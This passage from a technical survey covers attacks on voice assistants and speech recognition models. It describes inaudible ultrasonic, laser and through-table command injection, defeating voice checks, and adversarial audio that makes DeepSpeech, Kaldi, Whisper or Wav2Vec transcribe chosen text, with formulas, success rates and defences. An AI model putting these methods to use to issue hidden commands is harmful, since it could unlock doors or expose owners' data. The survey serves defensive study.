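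All 17 voice-controlled products tested were vulnerable. An attack counted as successful at a given distance only if the device recognised four commands three times in a row. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's, the attack succeeded against a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones were much less sensitive. Even with a stronger beam, the attack worked only up to 10 metres on an iPhone XR and 5 metres on a Galaxy S9.

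The team also controlled a Google Home in a fourth-floor office from a bell tower 75 metres away. The beam passed through a closed double-pane window, a barrier that had stopped Roy and colleagues' ultrasound.

The laser's main limitation is that it needs a clear line of sight to a small opening in the device. A wall blocks it, and thick fabric over the microphone might too. Phones are difficult targets because people move them around. Sugawara and colleagues showed that a wider beam makes precise aiming unnecessary, but they tested it only at about 10 metres. An owner might also notice the spot of light. An infrared laser's spot is invisible, but for safety reasons the team tested one only at 30 cm.

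The harm depends on what the owner has connected to the assistant. Garage door openers often required no code. A popular smart lock required one but allowed unlimited guesses, so a program speaking every four-digit code aloud would have opened the door within 36 hours. Alexa's own code check allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app. The researchers unlocked a Tesla but couldn't start it without the key nearby. They started a Ford's engine, but it shut off when they shifted out of "Park".

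### Through the table

In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent commands to a phone through the table it lay on, using a small ultrasonic source hidden under the tabletop. To rule out a path through the air, they blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. DolphinAttack then failed on that phone, but SurfingAttack still worked.

SurfingAttack succeeded on 15 of 17 phones, whichever way they lay, and failed on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Galaxy Note 10+. Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on the Note and on a vulnerable Xiaomi phone, and only the Xiaomi responded to the commands. They attributed the difference to the phone's body. The signal travelled 30 feet along a strip of aluminium but faded after about half a metre on fibreboard. The attack failed on a plastic table, and a tablecloth with a soft non-woven backing blocked it. It also failed on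 the Echo and Google Home, so it threatened a different set of devices from the laser attack.

In solid materials, unlike in air, different frequencies travel at different speeds, so a command blurs as it spreads. This effect is called dispersion. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimated the distance to the phone from the sound it made when its owner put it down on the table. A speech model then generated a command with the opposite distortion, so that the two largely cancelled out.

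SUAD woke the assistants on six phones, including an iPhone 13 and a Galaxy S24, with a median success rate above 89.8%, compared with no more than 74% for SurfingAttack. SUAD's commands after the wake word succeeded less often, with a median above 82.8%. SUAD succeeded at least 50% of the time at distances of up to 158 cm on wood and 113 cm on fibreboard.

The improvement over SurfingAttack is harder to judge. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SurfingAttack reached 49 cm on steel and 55 cm on plastic, whereas Yan and colleagues had reported at least 95 cm on steel and total failure on plastic. The tables and equipment evidently differed, so the comparison holds only for the 2025 setup. Liu and colleagues also trained their model on the same table materials they used in the tests, with voice recordings from only five people. Still, the results show that recent phones remain vulnerable to an attacker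 who can hide equipment under a table.

### Voice checks and spoken replies

Many phones respond to a wake word only in the owner's voice, but this doesn't reliably stop a stranger's hidden commands. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it. Once awake, Siri accepted commands in all 89 voices because it didn't check the voice again.

Sugawara and colleagues found the same gap in Google's phones. A device trained on a woman's voice obeyed a recording in which she said the wake word and a man spoke the command. For each of the four phones and tablets they tested, they also found a synthetic voice that passed as the owner's among the 18 English voices in an online service. By 2025, attackers no longer had to guess which voice would work, because the model in SUAD copied the owner's voice from two or three seconds of recorded speech.

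Smart speakers had even weaker protection. When Sugawara and colleagues tested them, voice recognition was off by default and was used mainly to personalise content. The Google and Alexa speakers blocked purchases requested in an unfamiliar voice but still let that voice unlock doors.

Spoken replies can reveal an attack, since a phone that announces "your door is open" would alert anyone nearby. To prevent this, several teams first sent a silent command to lower the volume. Yan and colleagues then picked up the quiet replies with a microphone hidden under the table, which let them hold a conversation with the assistant. In demonstrations, they had a phone read out a passcode from a text message and call a friend of its owner, then spoke to the friend in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. In a laboratory test, five volunteers noticed nothing as long as they didn't look at their screens.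 The test was small, and a phone's screen or a speaker's lights can still reveal an attack.

An attacker who plays hidden commands through the victim's own speaker can't silence replies from Alexa, Cortana or Google Assistant by turning down the volume, because that would silence the commands too. Xia and colleagues found an exception in Siri, whose replies have a separate volume control.

### Filters, shields and detectors

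The most direct defense against ultrasound is to filter it out before the amplifier can distort it. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that such filters reduce the effect but that changing commercial microphones or attaching external filters is difficult in practice. It proposes using acoustic metamaterials, which are structures built to control how sound travels. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) demonstrates that attackers can use them too.

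Zhang and colleagues cited the microphone in the iPhone 6 Plus as an example of a resistant one. Xia and colleagues later traced its resistance to an amplifier with low gain, which keeps the squared term small. They advised against copying this design, because low gain also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice.

A manufacturer could defend against lasers by placing a barrier inside the microphone that blocks straight beams but lets sound bend around it. The barrier would also have to block infrared and ultraviolet light. Software could also compare the signals from a device's microphones, since speech reaches all of them and a narrow beam hits only one. Sugawara and colleagues point out that a wide beam or several lasers might defeat that check. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) describes another approach, which looks for artefacts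 that the laser leaves in the recorded audio.

Ultrasonic attacks also leave traces, one of which the formula above predicts. The microphone outputs $m(t)^2$ along with the speech $m(t)$. In the example, this squared signal was the 2 kHz tone. With a real voice, part of it falls below 50 hertz, where human speech has almost no energy, and it rises and falls with the voice. Fans and wind also produce low-frequency sound, so Roy and colleagues checked whether the low frequencies followed the speech. They also measured whether the waveform was skewed towards positive values, because a square is never negative. In their tests, their detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. It still worked when several kinds of noise were added to hide the trace, but the researchers had no proof that every attack must leave one.

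The evidence for other detectors is weaker. Zhang and colleagues' classifier sorted all its test recordings correctly, but there were only 14. It relied on differences in the 500 to 1,000 Hz range, which Yan and colleagues didn't find in sound that had travelled through a table. Yan and colleagues proposed looking for unusual energy between 10 and 20 kHz instead, which is impossible on phones that filter out those frequencies.

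Xia and colleagues report that a carefully made signal like theirs can evade the earlier software detectors. The worked example shows one possible reason: without the tone at 29 kHz, no two tones differ by 2 kHz, so the second tone that would reveal the attack disappears. Real speech contains many frequencies that still mix with one another, so some trace should remain, but it may be too weak or too different for a detector built around the original attack. Their own detector made no errors, but they tested it only in simulation because they had no access to the assistants' code.

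Some defences check where a sound comes from. EarArray, by Li and colleagues, compares the sound reaching different microphones, because ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. Roy and colleagues had tried a similar comparison and defeated it themselves by aiming two ultrasonic beams from opposite sides. Speaker-Sonar, by Lee and co-authors, tracks the user with inaudible sound and rejects commands from any other direction. It rejected remote attacks with an average accuracy of 95.5% within 2 metres.

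SUAD disrupts ultrasonic commands instead of trying to detect them. The phone's speaker constantly plays a quiet 18 kHz signal that carries interference, itself a form of adversarial audio. When nothing else is playing at such high frequencies, the interference stays there and has little effect on speech recognition. During an ultrasonic attack, the microphone's squared term mixes the two sounds and shifts the interference into the range of speech, where it garbles the command.

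At 50 cm, the phone's interfering signal blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack, while owners' ordinary commands still worked. The tests varied the frequency and timing of the attacks but did not include commands designed to withstand the interference. The phone must also play the signal constantly, at a frequency that some children can hear.

### What manufacturers have changed

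Sugawara and colleagues informed Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, Tesla, Ford, the lock maker August and a major microphone supplier before publishing their findings in November 2019. Yan and colleagues report that in March 2019 Google replaced voice unlocking on phones with a setting that controls what the assistant may reveal while the phone is locked. They don't say whether Google did this because of hidden commands. If the owner turns the setting off, an attacker can't make a locked phone read out personal messages, but Yan and colleagues say that their attack still works when the setting is left on, as it often is. Owners of recent iPhones and Android phones could also disable the assistant on the lock screen.

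These changes limit what a hidden command can do, but the microphone can still pick it up. The iPhone 13 and Galaxy S24 in Liu and colleagues' tests still turned ultrasound into usable speech eight years after DolphinAttack. Their results don't show whether newer smart speakers are better protected against lasers, which would require different hardware or checks. A software update could add a detector to existing devices, whereas a redesigned microphone would protect only people who buy a new device.

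## Adversarial audio computed from the recognition model

Ultrasound and laser attacks exploit the microphone. Attackers can also target the recognition model, using adversarial audio that the microphone records accurately but the model transcribes as words nobody said.

### Commands that sound like noise

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) produced garbled commands that people could hear but often couldn't understand. Their black-box method relied on the recogniser discarding much of a recording when it computes acoustic features. They reduced a spoken command to these features and rebuilt a waveform from them, adding noise, so that the recording kept what the recogniser uses but lost much of what people need to understand speech.

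The team played normal and garbled versions of three commands to two phones with Google's recogniser, from about three metres away and with background noise. The phones understood 85% of the normal commands and 60% of the garbled ones, while online workers understood 81% and 41%. The garbled "OK Google" worked best, as the phones understood it 95% of the time and people 22%. "Call 911" failed as a hidden command, because people understood the garbled version 94% of the time and the phones only 40%. The researchers had judged that version unintelligible before they tested it on listeners.

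A white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, produced commands that were much harder for people to understand. Sphinx used a hidden Markov model, whose output depends little on how long each speech sound lasts. People rely on those lengths, so the researchers made each sound about four frames long instead of the usual dozen or so. The command "okay google, take a picture" worked 82 times out of 100 when played half a metre from a microphone. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of white-box commands had the right meaning. When the researchers placed a garbled phrase between two normal ones, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most listeners probably took it for noise.

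The picture command took 32 hours to generate because the method had to play and re-record the sound many times. The team also trained a detector that recognised its garbled commands with 99.8% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues pointed out when they introduced DolphinAttack that these commands are still conspicuous. An owner who hears a burst of noise just before the phone takes a picture has reason to be suspicious.

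### A small change with a chosen transcript

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, started from an existing recording and changed it only slightly. They had full access to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent recogniser. If $x$ is the recording, $\delta$ is the change and $t$ is the text the attacker wants, the attack looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t)$$

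The first term measures the size of the change as the sum of its squared samples. The second is the model's loss on the attacker's text, which is high when the model gives that text a low probability. The constant $c$ balances the two. The attack also limits the largest sample of $\delta$ and lowers the limit after each success until it can't find a solution.

Engineers train a recognition model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on correct transcripts of a fixed set of recordings. The attack instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts a recording to lower the loss on a false transcript. At each step, it computes a gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each sample's value would reduce the loss.

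DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. The attacker wants a particular sentence, but it doesn't matter which frame produces which letter, so the loss has to allow for different timings. To turn a sequence of frame labels into text, the system merges repeated labels and then removes the blanks. For example, "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from being merged.

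Any sequence of labels that gives the right text is called an alignment. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which engineers also use to train such models, adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} \prod_{i} y^{\,i}_{\pi_i} \qquad\qquad \text{CTC loss} = -\log \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is an alignment of $t$, and $y^{\,i}_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the model gives in frame $i$ to the label that $\pi$ has there. As a made-up example, suppose the text is "no", the recording has three frames, and the model gives these probabilities:

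| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five alignments give "no":

- "n n o": 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108
- "n o o": 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108
- "n o blank": 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054
- "n blank o": 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144
- "blank n o": 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054

The total is 0.468, so the loss is $-\ln 0.468$, or about 0.76. If an attacker changed the sound so that the total rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.11. A five-second recording has 250 frames and too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm can compute the sum without enumerating each one.

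The change must control the output at many time steps together because the formula multiplies probabilities across all frames of an alignment, so one very low probability makes the whole alignment unlikely. The attack has to produce the new letters in the right order and suppress the old ones, since a single leftover letter makes the text wrong. Because DeepSpeech is recurrent, a change that corrects one letter can also disturb every letter after it.

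For this reason, Carlini and Wagner optimised the whole recording at once, whereas the attack on Sphinx had built its sound one frame at a time. They also tried a faster method from image recognition that takes a single step in the direction of the gradient. It could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen one, because the model's response to changes in the audio is too non-linear for one step to reach the target.

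The full attack succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and counted a success only if DeepSpeech's output matched the chosen transcript exactly. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its largest sample was about 1/35 the size of the recording's largest. In 95% of cases it was between 15 and 45 decibels quieter. At 15 decibels, its largest sample is about 1/6 the size of the recording's, which people might well hear. Carlini and Wagner published samples for readers to judge but didn't run a listening test.

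A change that was on average 20 decibels quieter than the music could also make the recognition model transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence. An empty transcript was the easiest target, requiring a change more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech.

A refined version of the attack no longer altered the audio to favour a letter once that letter was the most likely one in its frame, which made the average change 7 decibels quieter. This version worked reliably only if the recogniser took the most likely label in each frame. If the recogniser compared many candidate sentences instead, the output was often close to the attacker's text but not exact. Random noise too faint to affect ordinary transcripts made the quietest examples fail, and none of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived random noise or MP3 compression,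 but the change had to be about 10 or 15 decibels louder.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, computed adversarial audio that still worked when played through a loudspeaker. While optimising the change to the audio, they applied simulated room echo, random noise and a filter to it, which favoured changes that would survive real playback. They report the first such attack to work over the air on a recurrent recogniser, and listeners hardly noticed the change.

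### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Whether people hear a change to a recording depends on the sounds around it, not just on its size. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz, for example, makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. A loud sound can also mask a quieter one that comes just after it. MP3 compression saves space by discarding sounds that are masked in these ways.

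In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) calculated from the original recording how loud a sound must be at each moment and frequency for people to hear it, then tried to keep the attack's changes below that threshold. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model. They also partly reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo's software and found evidence that it used Kaldi too.

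The team first used Kaldi to find the timing of the attacker's text that best fitted the original sound, which raised the success rate and reduced the noise. The method then succeeded in 91 to 98 percent of attempts, depending on the material and on how strictly it applied the thresholds. The 98 percent rate was for speech recordings in which the changes could exceed the thresholds by up to 40 decibels. A ten-second recording took less than two minutes to prepare, compared with about an hour for one of Carlini and Wagner's examples. The recordings also contained less noise than those produced by CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs.

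In a listening test, 22 people typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones, and nobody recognized the hidden text. In a second test, 27 people compared altered recordings with the originals and usually rated the originals higher. People could often hear a difference when they had both versions, but a victim would normally hear only one. Schönherr and colleagues fed every recording to Kaldi as a file, so these results don't apply to sound played in a room.

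Speech recognition depends little on sounds that people can't hear, so developers can filter them out. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a filter that removed high frequencies restored the original transcript for 90.11% of examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The filter also noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary speech. MP3 compression was less effective against psychoacoustic hiding, because it garbled the attacker's text but didn't restore the original transcript.

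Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, avoided most of the loss in accuracy by retraining Kaldi on filtered sound. They removed everything below the hearing threshold or outside 200 to 7,000 hertz. The original psychoacoustic attack then failed completely, while the word error rate on ordinary speech rose only from 5.90% to 6.10%. Without retraining, Kaldi's error rate on filtered speech was 8.74%, so the standard model had evidently learned to use parts of the recording that people can't hear.

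The team also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and included it in the optimisation. When the filter removed only what people can't hear, this attacker succeeded with all 50 test recordings. Stronger filters also removed some audible sound, and successes fell to 27, then 2, then 0. The strongest filter raised the ordinary word error rate to 7.83%. The attack might still have succeeded against it with other recordings.

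Successful attacks on the filtered system were also louder. At the settings where only two attacks succeeded, the added noise contained more energy than the speech. A hearing study with 355 participants confirmed that people could easily distinguish these recordings from clean ones. The system was designed to make attacks easier to hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that no recogniser can block every attack, since an attacker can always play the command itself, but that a defence can force the attacker to make a sound that people notice.

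### Attacks on Whisper and Wav2Vec

Later attacks target transformer models such as Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings before it is trained to transcribe, and Whisper. Some of these attacks make the model output a transcript the attacker has chosen, as the DeepSpeech and Kaldi attacks did, while others only make the transcript wrong. Making it wrong is much easier, because the attacker only has to raise the loss on the correct text and almost any error will do.

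Some attacks only make a transcript wrong, without aiming for a particular text. If a recogniser gets most words wrong, it is useless for captions or medical notes, and some people may want to make their conversations impossible to transcribe. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner considered such attacks mostly uninteresting, since a misspelled word does little for an attacker. Researchers measure these attacks by the word error rate against what the speaker said, so a rate of 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the attacks worked.

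**Silencing Whisper.** Whisper ends a transcript by producing a special token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second sound that makes the model produce this token immediately. When they added the sound to the start of a recording, Whisper returned an empty transcript more than 97% of the time. An empty transcript is the only one this attack imposes.

The muting sound is universal, meaning the same clip works with any recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say. Carlini and Wagner had left open whether universal changes were possible for audio. This one worked on different collections of speech and could also disrupt other speech-processing tasks. It is specific to Whisper, though, and Raina and colleagues had to train it on several Whisper models at once for it to work on more than one. They suggest transcribing each recording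 with several different models as a defence.

**Making Wav2Vec output a chosen sentence.** It is still difficult to make a recogniser output a full sentence of the attacker's choice over the air. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, combined psychoacoustic hiding with simulations of more than 700 rooms. The best version produced the exact text in 4 of 10 plays, took 11.5 hours to generate and still sounded like noise in the recording. The average word error rate against the attacker's text was 9%, so the failed plays came close. The attack never succeeded without the room simulations.

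Protopopov also found that the change was more reliable when it was closer to the hearing threshold, with exact matches rising from 0 to 4 in 10. This is surprising because echo and noise should wipe out a quieter change more easily. However, the quieter version was also optimised with more than ten times as much computing time, which may explain the improvement.

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caused severe transcription errors by changing learned features of the speech instead of adding noise to the recording. They used one network to extract the features and changed them slightly. They then rebuilt the recording with a vocoder, a network that generates speech from features. They calculated the changes using the small version of Whisper, whose word error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same altered recordings produced word error rates of 52.96% on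 a large version of Whisper and 42.12% on Wav2Vec 2.0, although the attack had used neither model.

Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals and transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%.

Liao and colleagues also played 100 utterances by three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 7.45% for the clean versions and 78.23% for the attacked ones, so playback and re-recording caused only a small part of the errors. The phones faced the loudspeaker indoors and the volume stayed fixed, so the test doesn't show what would happen at a distance or in a noisy street. The attacker must have the recording in advance, because the method replaces the entire sound.

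**Disrupting live speech.** *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that disrupts speech recognition by generating noise for words that haven't been spoken yet. The system listens to the first few seconds of speech, transcribes them and uses a language model to predict the next words. A small network then uses the sound, the transcript and the prediction to generate three seconds of noise with one hundredth of the energy of the speech it covers. At its most effective, the attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63%. An earlier attack that used only sound reached 12.23% under the same conditions.

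But the 35.63% rate applies only if the noise starts immediately after the system has listened for one second. In practice, the system needed 0.6 seconds on average to generate the noise. With a delay of half a second, the rate was only 16.26%, lower than the 19.57% from the same network without any text. Text still helped at that delay if the system had listened for longer, but the gain was much smaller than in the best case.

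It is also unclear how much the prediction itself contributes. When Xie and colleagues replaced it with a transcript of what the speaker went on to say, the best result fell from 35.63% to 23.53%. If the attack succeeded because its predictions were accurate, the real words should have made it stronger. The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that giving the network some text during training and use makes its noise more effective.

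The live attack had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper, whose word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to make up for damaged sound. The feature-vocoder attack did transfer between Whisper and Wav2Vec, so different designs don't always protect a model. Xie and colleagues haven't tested their attack over the air or against a defender who adapts to it.

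### Defences and attackers who know about them

Many defences exploit the fragility of adversarial audio. Rounding the samples, lowering the sampling rate or filtering the sound usually changes the transcript of ordinary speech very little, so a recording whose transcript changes drastically is suspicious. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector on this principle. According to *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), it detected examples from four attacks with high success.

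Another detector transcribes part of a recording and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. In adversarial audio the two often differ, because the attacker designed the changes to work together over the whole recording. This test fails on utterances of only one or two words, which is a serious drawback for voice commands.

Liao and colleagues used WaveGuard's transformations to clean recordings before transcription. The universal muting sound raised the word error rate of an unprotected Whisper model to 99.52%, but with WaveGuard the rate was 7.62%, close to the 6.76% for clean speech. Under the feature-vocoder attack, the rate with WaveGuard was still 57.03%. Liao and colleagues didn't adapt any of the attacks to WaveGuard, so these figures apply only to attackers who don't take it into account. Even those attackers can get past the defence by changing the speech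 in a way it wasn't built to handle.

An attacker who knows which transformation a defender uses can include it in the optimisation, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, warn that transformations may then stop working, and propose varying the model's arithmetic instead of the sound. The same model can run with 32-bit numbers or with either of two 16-bit formats, and each format rounds results differently. Transcripts of ordinary speech hardly change, but an adversarial example tuned to one format often fails in another.

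The defence picks one of the three formats at random for each recording. Pizarro and colleagues tested it on examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method for a Whisper model running on 32-bit numbers. The model produced the attacker's exact text every time in that format, and 56% of the time when the format was chosen at random. Part of the remaining risk is unavoidable because the random choice matches the attacker's format a third of the time.

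An inexact match can also be dangerous, because a voice assistant might carry out a command with one wrong word. On a model that used Wav2Vec 2.0, random formats reduced exact matches to 61%, but the output still averaged only about 11 errors per hundred words of the attacker's text. The protection can also make recognition of clean speech less accurate. Most models showed almost no change, but one recurrent model's word error rate rose from 2.92% to 5.75% when it switched from one 16-bit format to the other.

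The same idea can serve as a detector that transcribes a recording in all three formats and measures how much the transcripts differ. Pizarro and colleagues report its performance as the probability that a random adversarial recording gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. That probability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, depending on the model, and the detector was weaker on Whisper and another transformer.

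They then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and optimised one change for all three formats at once. This attacker succeeded every time and reduced the detector's score to about 0.48. The added noise hardly increased, and the speech still had roughly 60 times its energy.

Finally, Pizarro and colleagues combined the three formats with a measure of the model's uncertainty at each step of its output. In the strongest version, the informed attacker still produced the chosen text every time and evaded detection, but needed far more noise. On average, the speech had about one to two times as much energy as the noise. This resembles the result for Dompteur, where informed attackers could still succeed but had to use audible noise. The evidence here is weaker because the researchers tested one model design on 100 German recordings and inferred from the noise level that people would hear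 it.

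## Attacks on commercial systems whose models are secret

Amazon, Apple and Google don't publish the models behind their assistants, so an attacker can't use those models directly to compute adversarial audio. Researchers have still made audio files that commercial transcription services transcribe as commands the researchers chose. Getting a device in a room to respond to the same audio has been much less reliable, and in recent tests plain speech in a cloned voice has worked better than hidden noise.

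### Substitute models and repeated queries

An attacker can compute adversarial audio on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. The substitute may be an open model, or one that the attacker trains to imitate the target, using the target's transcripts of recordings the attacker submits.

The other route is to query the target many times with slightly different sounds. Suppose the service returns a score $f(x)$ for the attacker's text when it receives the recording $x$. Changing one sample by a small amount $\delta$ and sending the recording again gives an estimate of the gradient for that sample:

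$$\frac{f(x+\delta) - f(x)}{\delta}$$

A five-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 80,000 samples, so measuring the effect of changing each one separately would take about 80,000 queries for a single step of the optimisation. Real attacks save queries by changing many samples at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists two attacks that use a model's prediction scores and still need about 300,000 queries each. One succeeded every time, but the other succeeded less than 40% of the time.

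If a service returns only text, a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the text the same, so the attacker learns nothing. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack called Occam overcomes this problem but needs up to 30,000 queries for one commercial service. Services charge for queries and limit how many one user can send. Siri and Samsung's assistant Bixby had no public transcription service to query.

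Both routes are harder for speech than for images. An image classifier picks one label, but a spoken command works only if the system recognizes several words correctly and in order. The sound also passes through noise filtering, feature extraction and often a language model. These stages differ between products and can remove the attacker's change or correct its effect.

*Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough comparison of attacks on commercial image and speech services. An earlier attack on image services trained a substitute model with 800 queries, and its examples transferred more than 90% of the time. The same approach with about 5,100 queries to Google's speech service produced one working command out of four, and that one failed on a Google Home speaker. The image attack used a simple dataset of handwritten digits, so the comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat.

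### CommanderSong

*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid commands in songs, which a radio station or video site could play to many people at once. The team computed the changes to the songs in a white-box attack on Kaldi. When they fed it more than 200 altered songs as files, Kaldi correctly transcribed 100% of the command words.

The team knew of no product that ran Kaldi, so it simulated one by recording the songs with a phone 1.5 metres from a loudspeaker and giving the recordings to Kaldi. The success rate ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and on which of two commands the song contained. The change had to be much louder to survive playback. The song had at least 25 times the energy of the change in the versions supplied directly as files, but less than 1.6 times in the versions for playback. None of the 204 people in a listening test identified a command.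 About 65% noticed something abnormal in the playback versions, and many of them blamed the loudspeaker or radio.

Yuan and colleagues then tried the songs on recognisers from iFLYTEK, which they say has 70% of the Chinese market. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time, both when the songs were uploaded as files to a transcription service and when a loudspeaker played them to a phone app. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on the service, which probably means that it recognised two of the three words, and 0% on the app. The app takes dictation, so a success meant only that the words appeared on a screen.

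None of the songs the team tried transferred to DeepSpeech. After the team adjusted ten of them further with Carlini and Wagner's method, DeepSpeech transcribed the command and Kaldi still did. A single sound can therefore fool two very different models, at least if the attacker has the parameters of both.

The songs were less effective against commercial assistants. Chen and colleagues later played CommanderSong audio for eight commands, ten times each, to Google, Microsoft and Amazon devices. Some samples woke a Google device, but no device carried out a command.

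### Devil's Whisper

The Devil's Whisper attack uses about 1,500 queries to the target to train a small model that imitates its responses to the commands of interest. The attacker then optimises the audio in turn on this model and a larger open Kaldi model, which supplies general knowledge of speech.

Chen and colleagues tried ten commands on each target in October 2019. The table shows how many worked with the open model alone and with both models.

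| Target | Open model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| **Audio files sent to a service** | | |
| Google, phone-call model | 10 | 10 |
| Google, command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft Bing | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1 | 4 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |
| **Audio played through a loudspeaker** | | |
| Google Assistant on a phone | 4 | 10 |
| Google Home | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 | 10 |
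| IBM (recording sent to the service) | 3 | 10 |

The study's headline figure, shown in the bottom half of the table, is 49 successful commands out of 50, or 98%. A command counted as a success if at least one altered song made the device act at least twice in up to 30 plays, so a command could succeed even if most plays failed. For 38 of the 50 commands, the song worked in more than a third of plays. In a separate test of eight commands at a distance of 5 to 15 centimetres, songs worked between three and nine times out of ten. The longest distance reported was 2 metres, for a command telling an Echo to turn off the light.

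No listener could make out half the words of a hidden command on first hearing, and only 1.4% could on the second. When the team simply mixed synthetic speech into the songs, loudly enough to work about as often as the hidden commands, 43% of listeners recognised half the words the first time. Two thirds of listeners heard noise in the Devil's Whisper songs, so an owner might notice that something was wrong without knowing what.

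The team had no Siri service to imitate, so it used songs made for other assistants. The seven songs it reports all worked in January 2019. By July none of them did, and only one of eight songs with plainly audible commands worked. Chen and colleagues suspect that Apple had updated Siri to ignore speech with music behind it.

### The dispute over transfer

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) argue in their survey, *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, that adversarial audio optimised against one speech recogniser is unlikely to fool another. In their experiments, it failed to do so even when the two models had the same design, settings, random seed and training data. They attribute this to the graphics processors used in training, which introduce small random differences that can lead otherwise identical models to draw different boundaries between transcripts. If so, an attacker would have to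 reproduce that randomness, which they consider unrealistic.

They name CommanderSong as the only optimised attack shown to transfer, and only in a limited sense. They explain that iFLYTEK probably used the same Kaldi model after fine-tuning it, or training it further, on its own data. They warn that adversarial audio may transfer between a public model and its fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning doesn't move the model's decision boundaries much. Their comparison table also marks Devil's Whisper as transferable. That attack fits their argument better than it first appears to, because it was developed using the target system's responses and did much worse without them.

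Later work supports the warning about fine-tuned models. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed noise using public models, including two versions of Whisper, and tested it on copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, without querying the fine-tuned models during the attack. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the speech had at least 500 times the energy of the noise. The attack still worked on models fine-tuned with up to 1,000 hours of speech. Many organisations build private recognisers by fine-tuning public models and rely on secrecy to protect them.

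The attack by Nafez and colleagues and the feature-vocoder attack by Liao and colleagues both cause transcription errors, but neither produces a sentence chosen by the attacker. The feature-vocoder attack transferred from Whisper to Wav2Vec 2.0, a quite different model. These results show that optimised audio can transfer between systems. They are also consistent with the narrower claim that audio optimised to produce a chosen sentence rarely works on an unrelated system, which a 2023 retest of published attacks supports.

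Secrecy can again provide some protection if the organisation fine-tunes its model to resist attacks computed on the public one. Nafez and colleagues did this and reduced the word error rate under attack to 27.8%. An attacker who knows the method can apply it to the public model with other data and compute attacks on the result instead. The researchers' first two techniques gave limited protection against this. Adding a third helped substantially but made the model somewhat weaker against the original attack.

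### The 2023 retest

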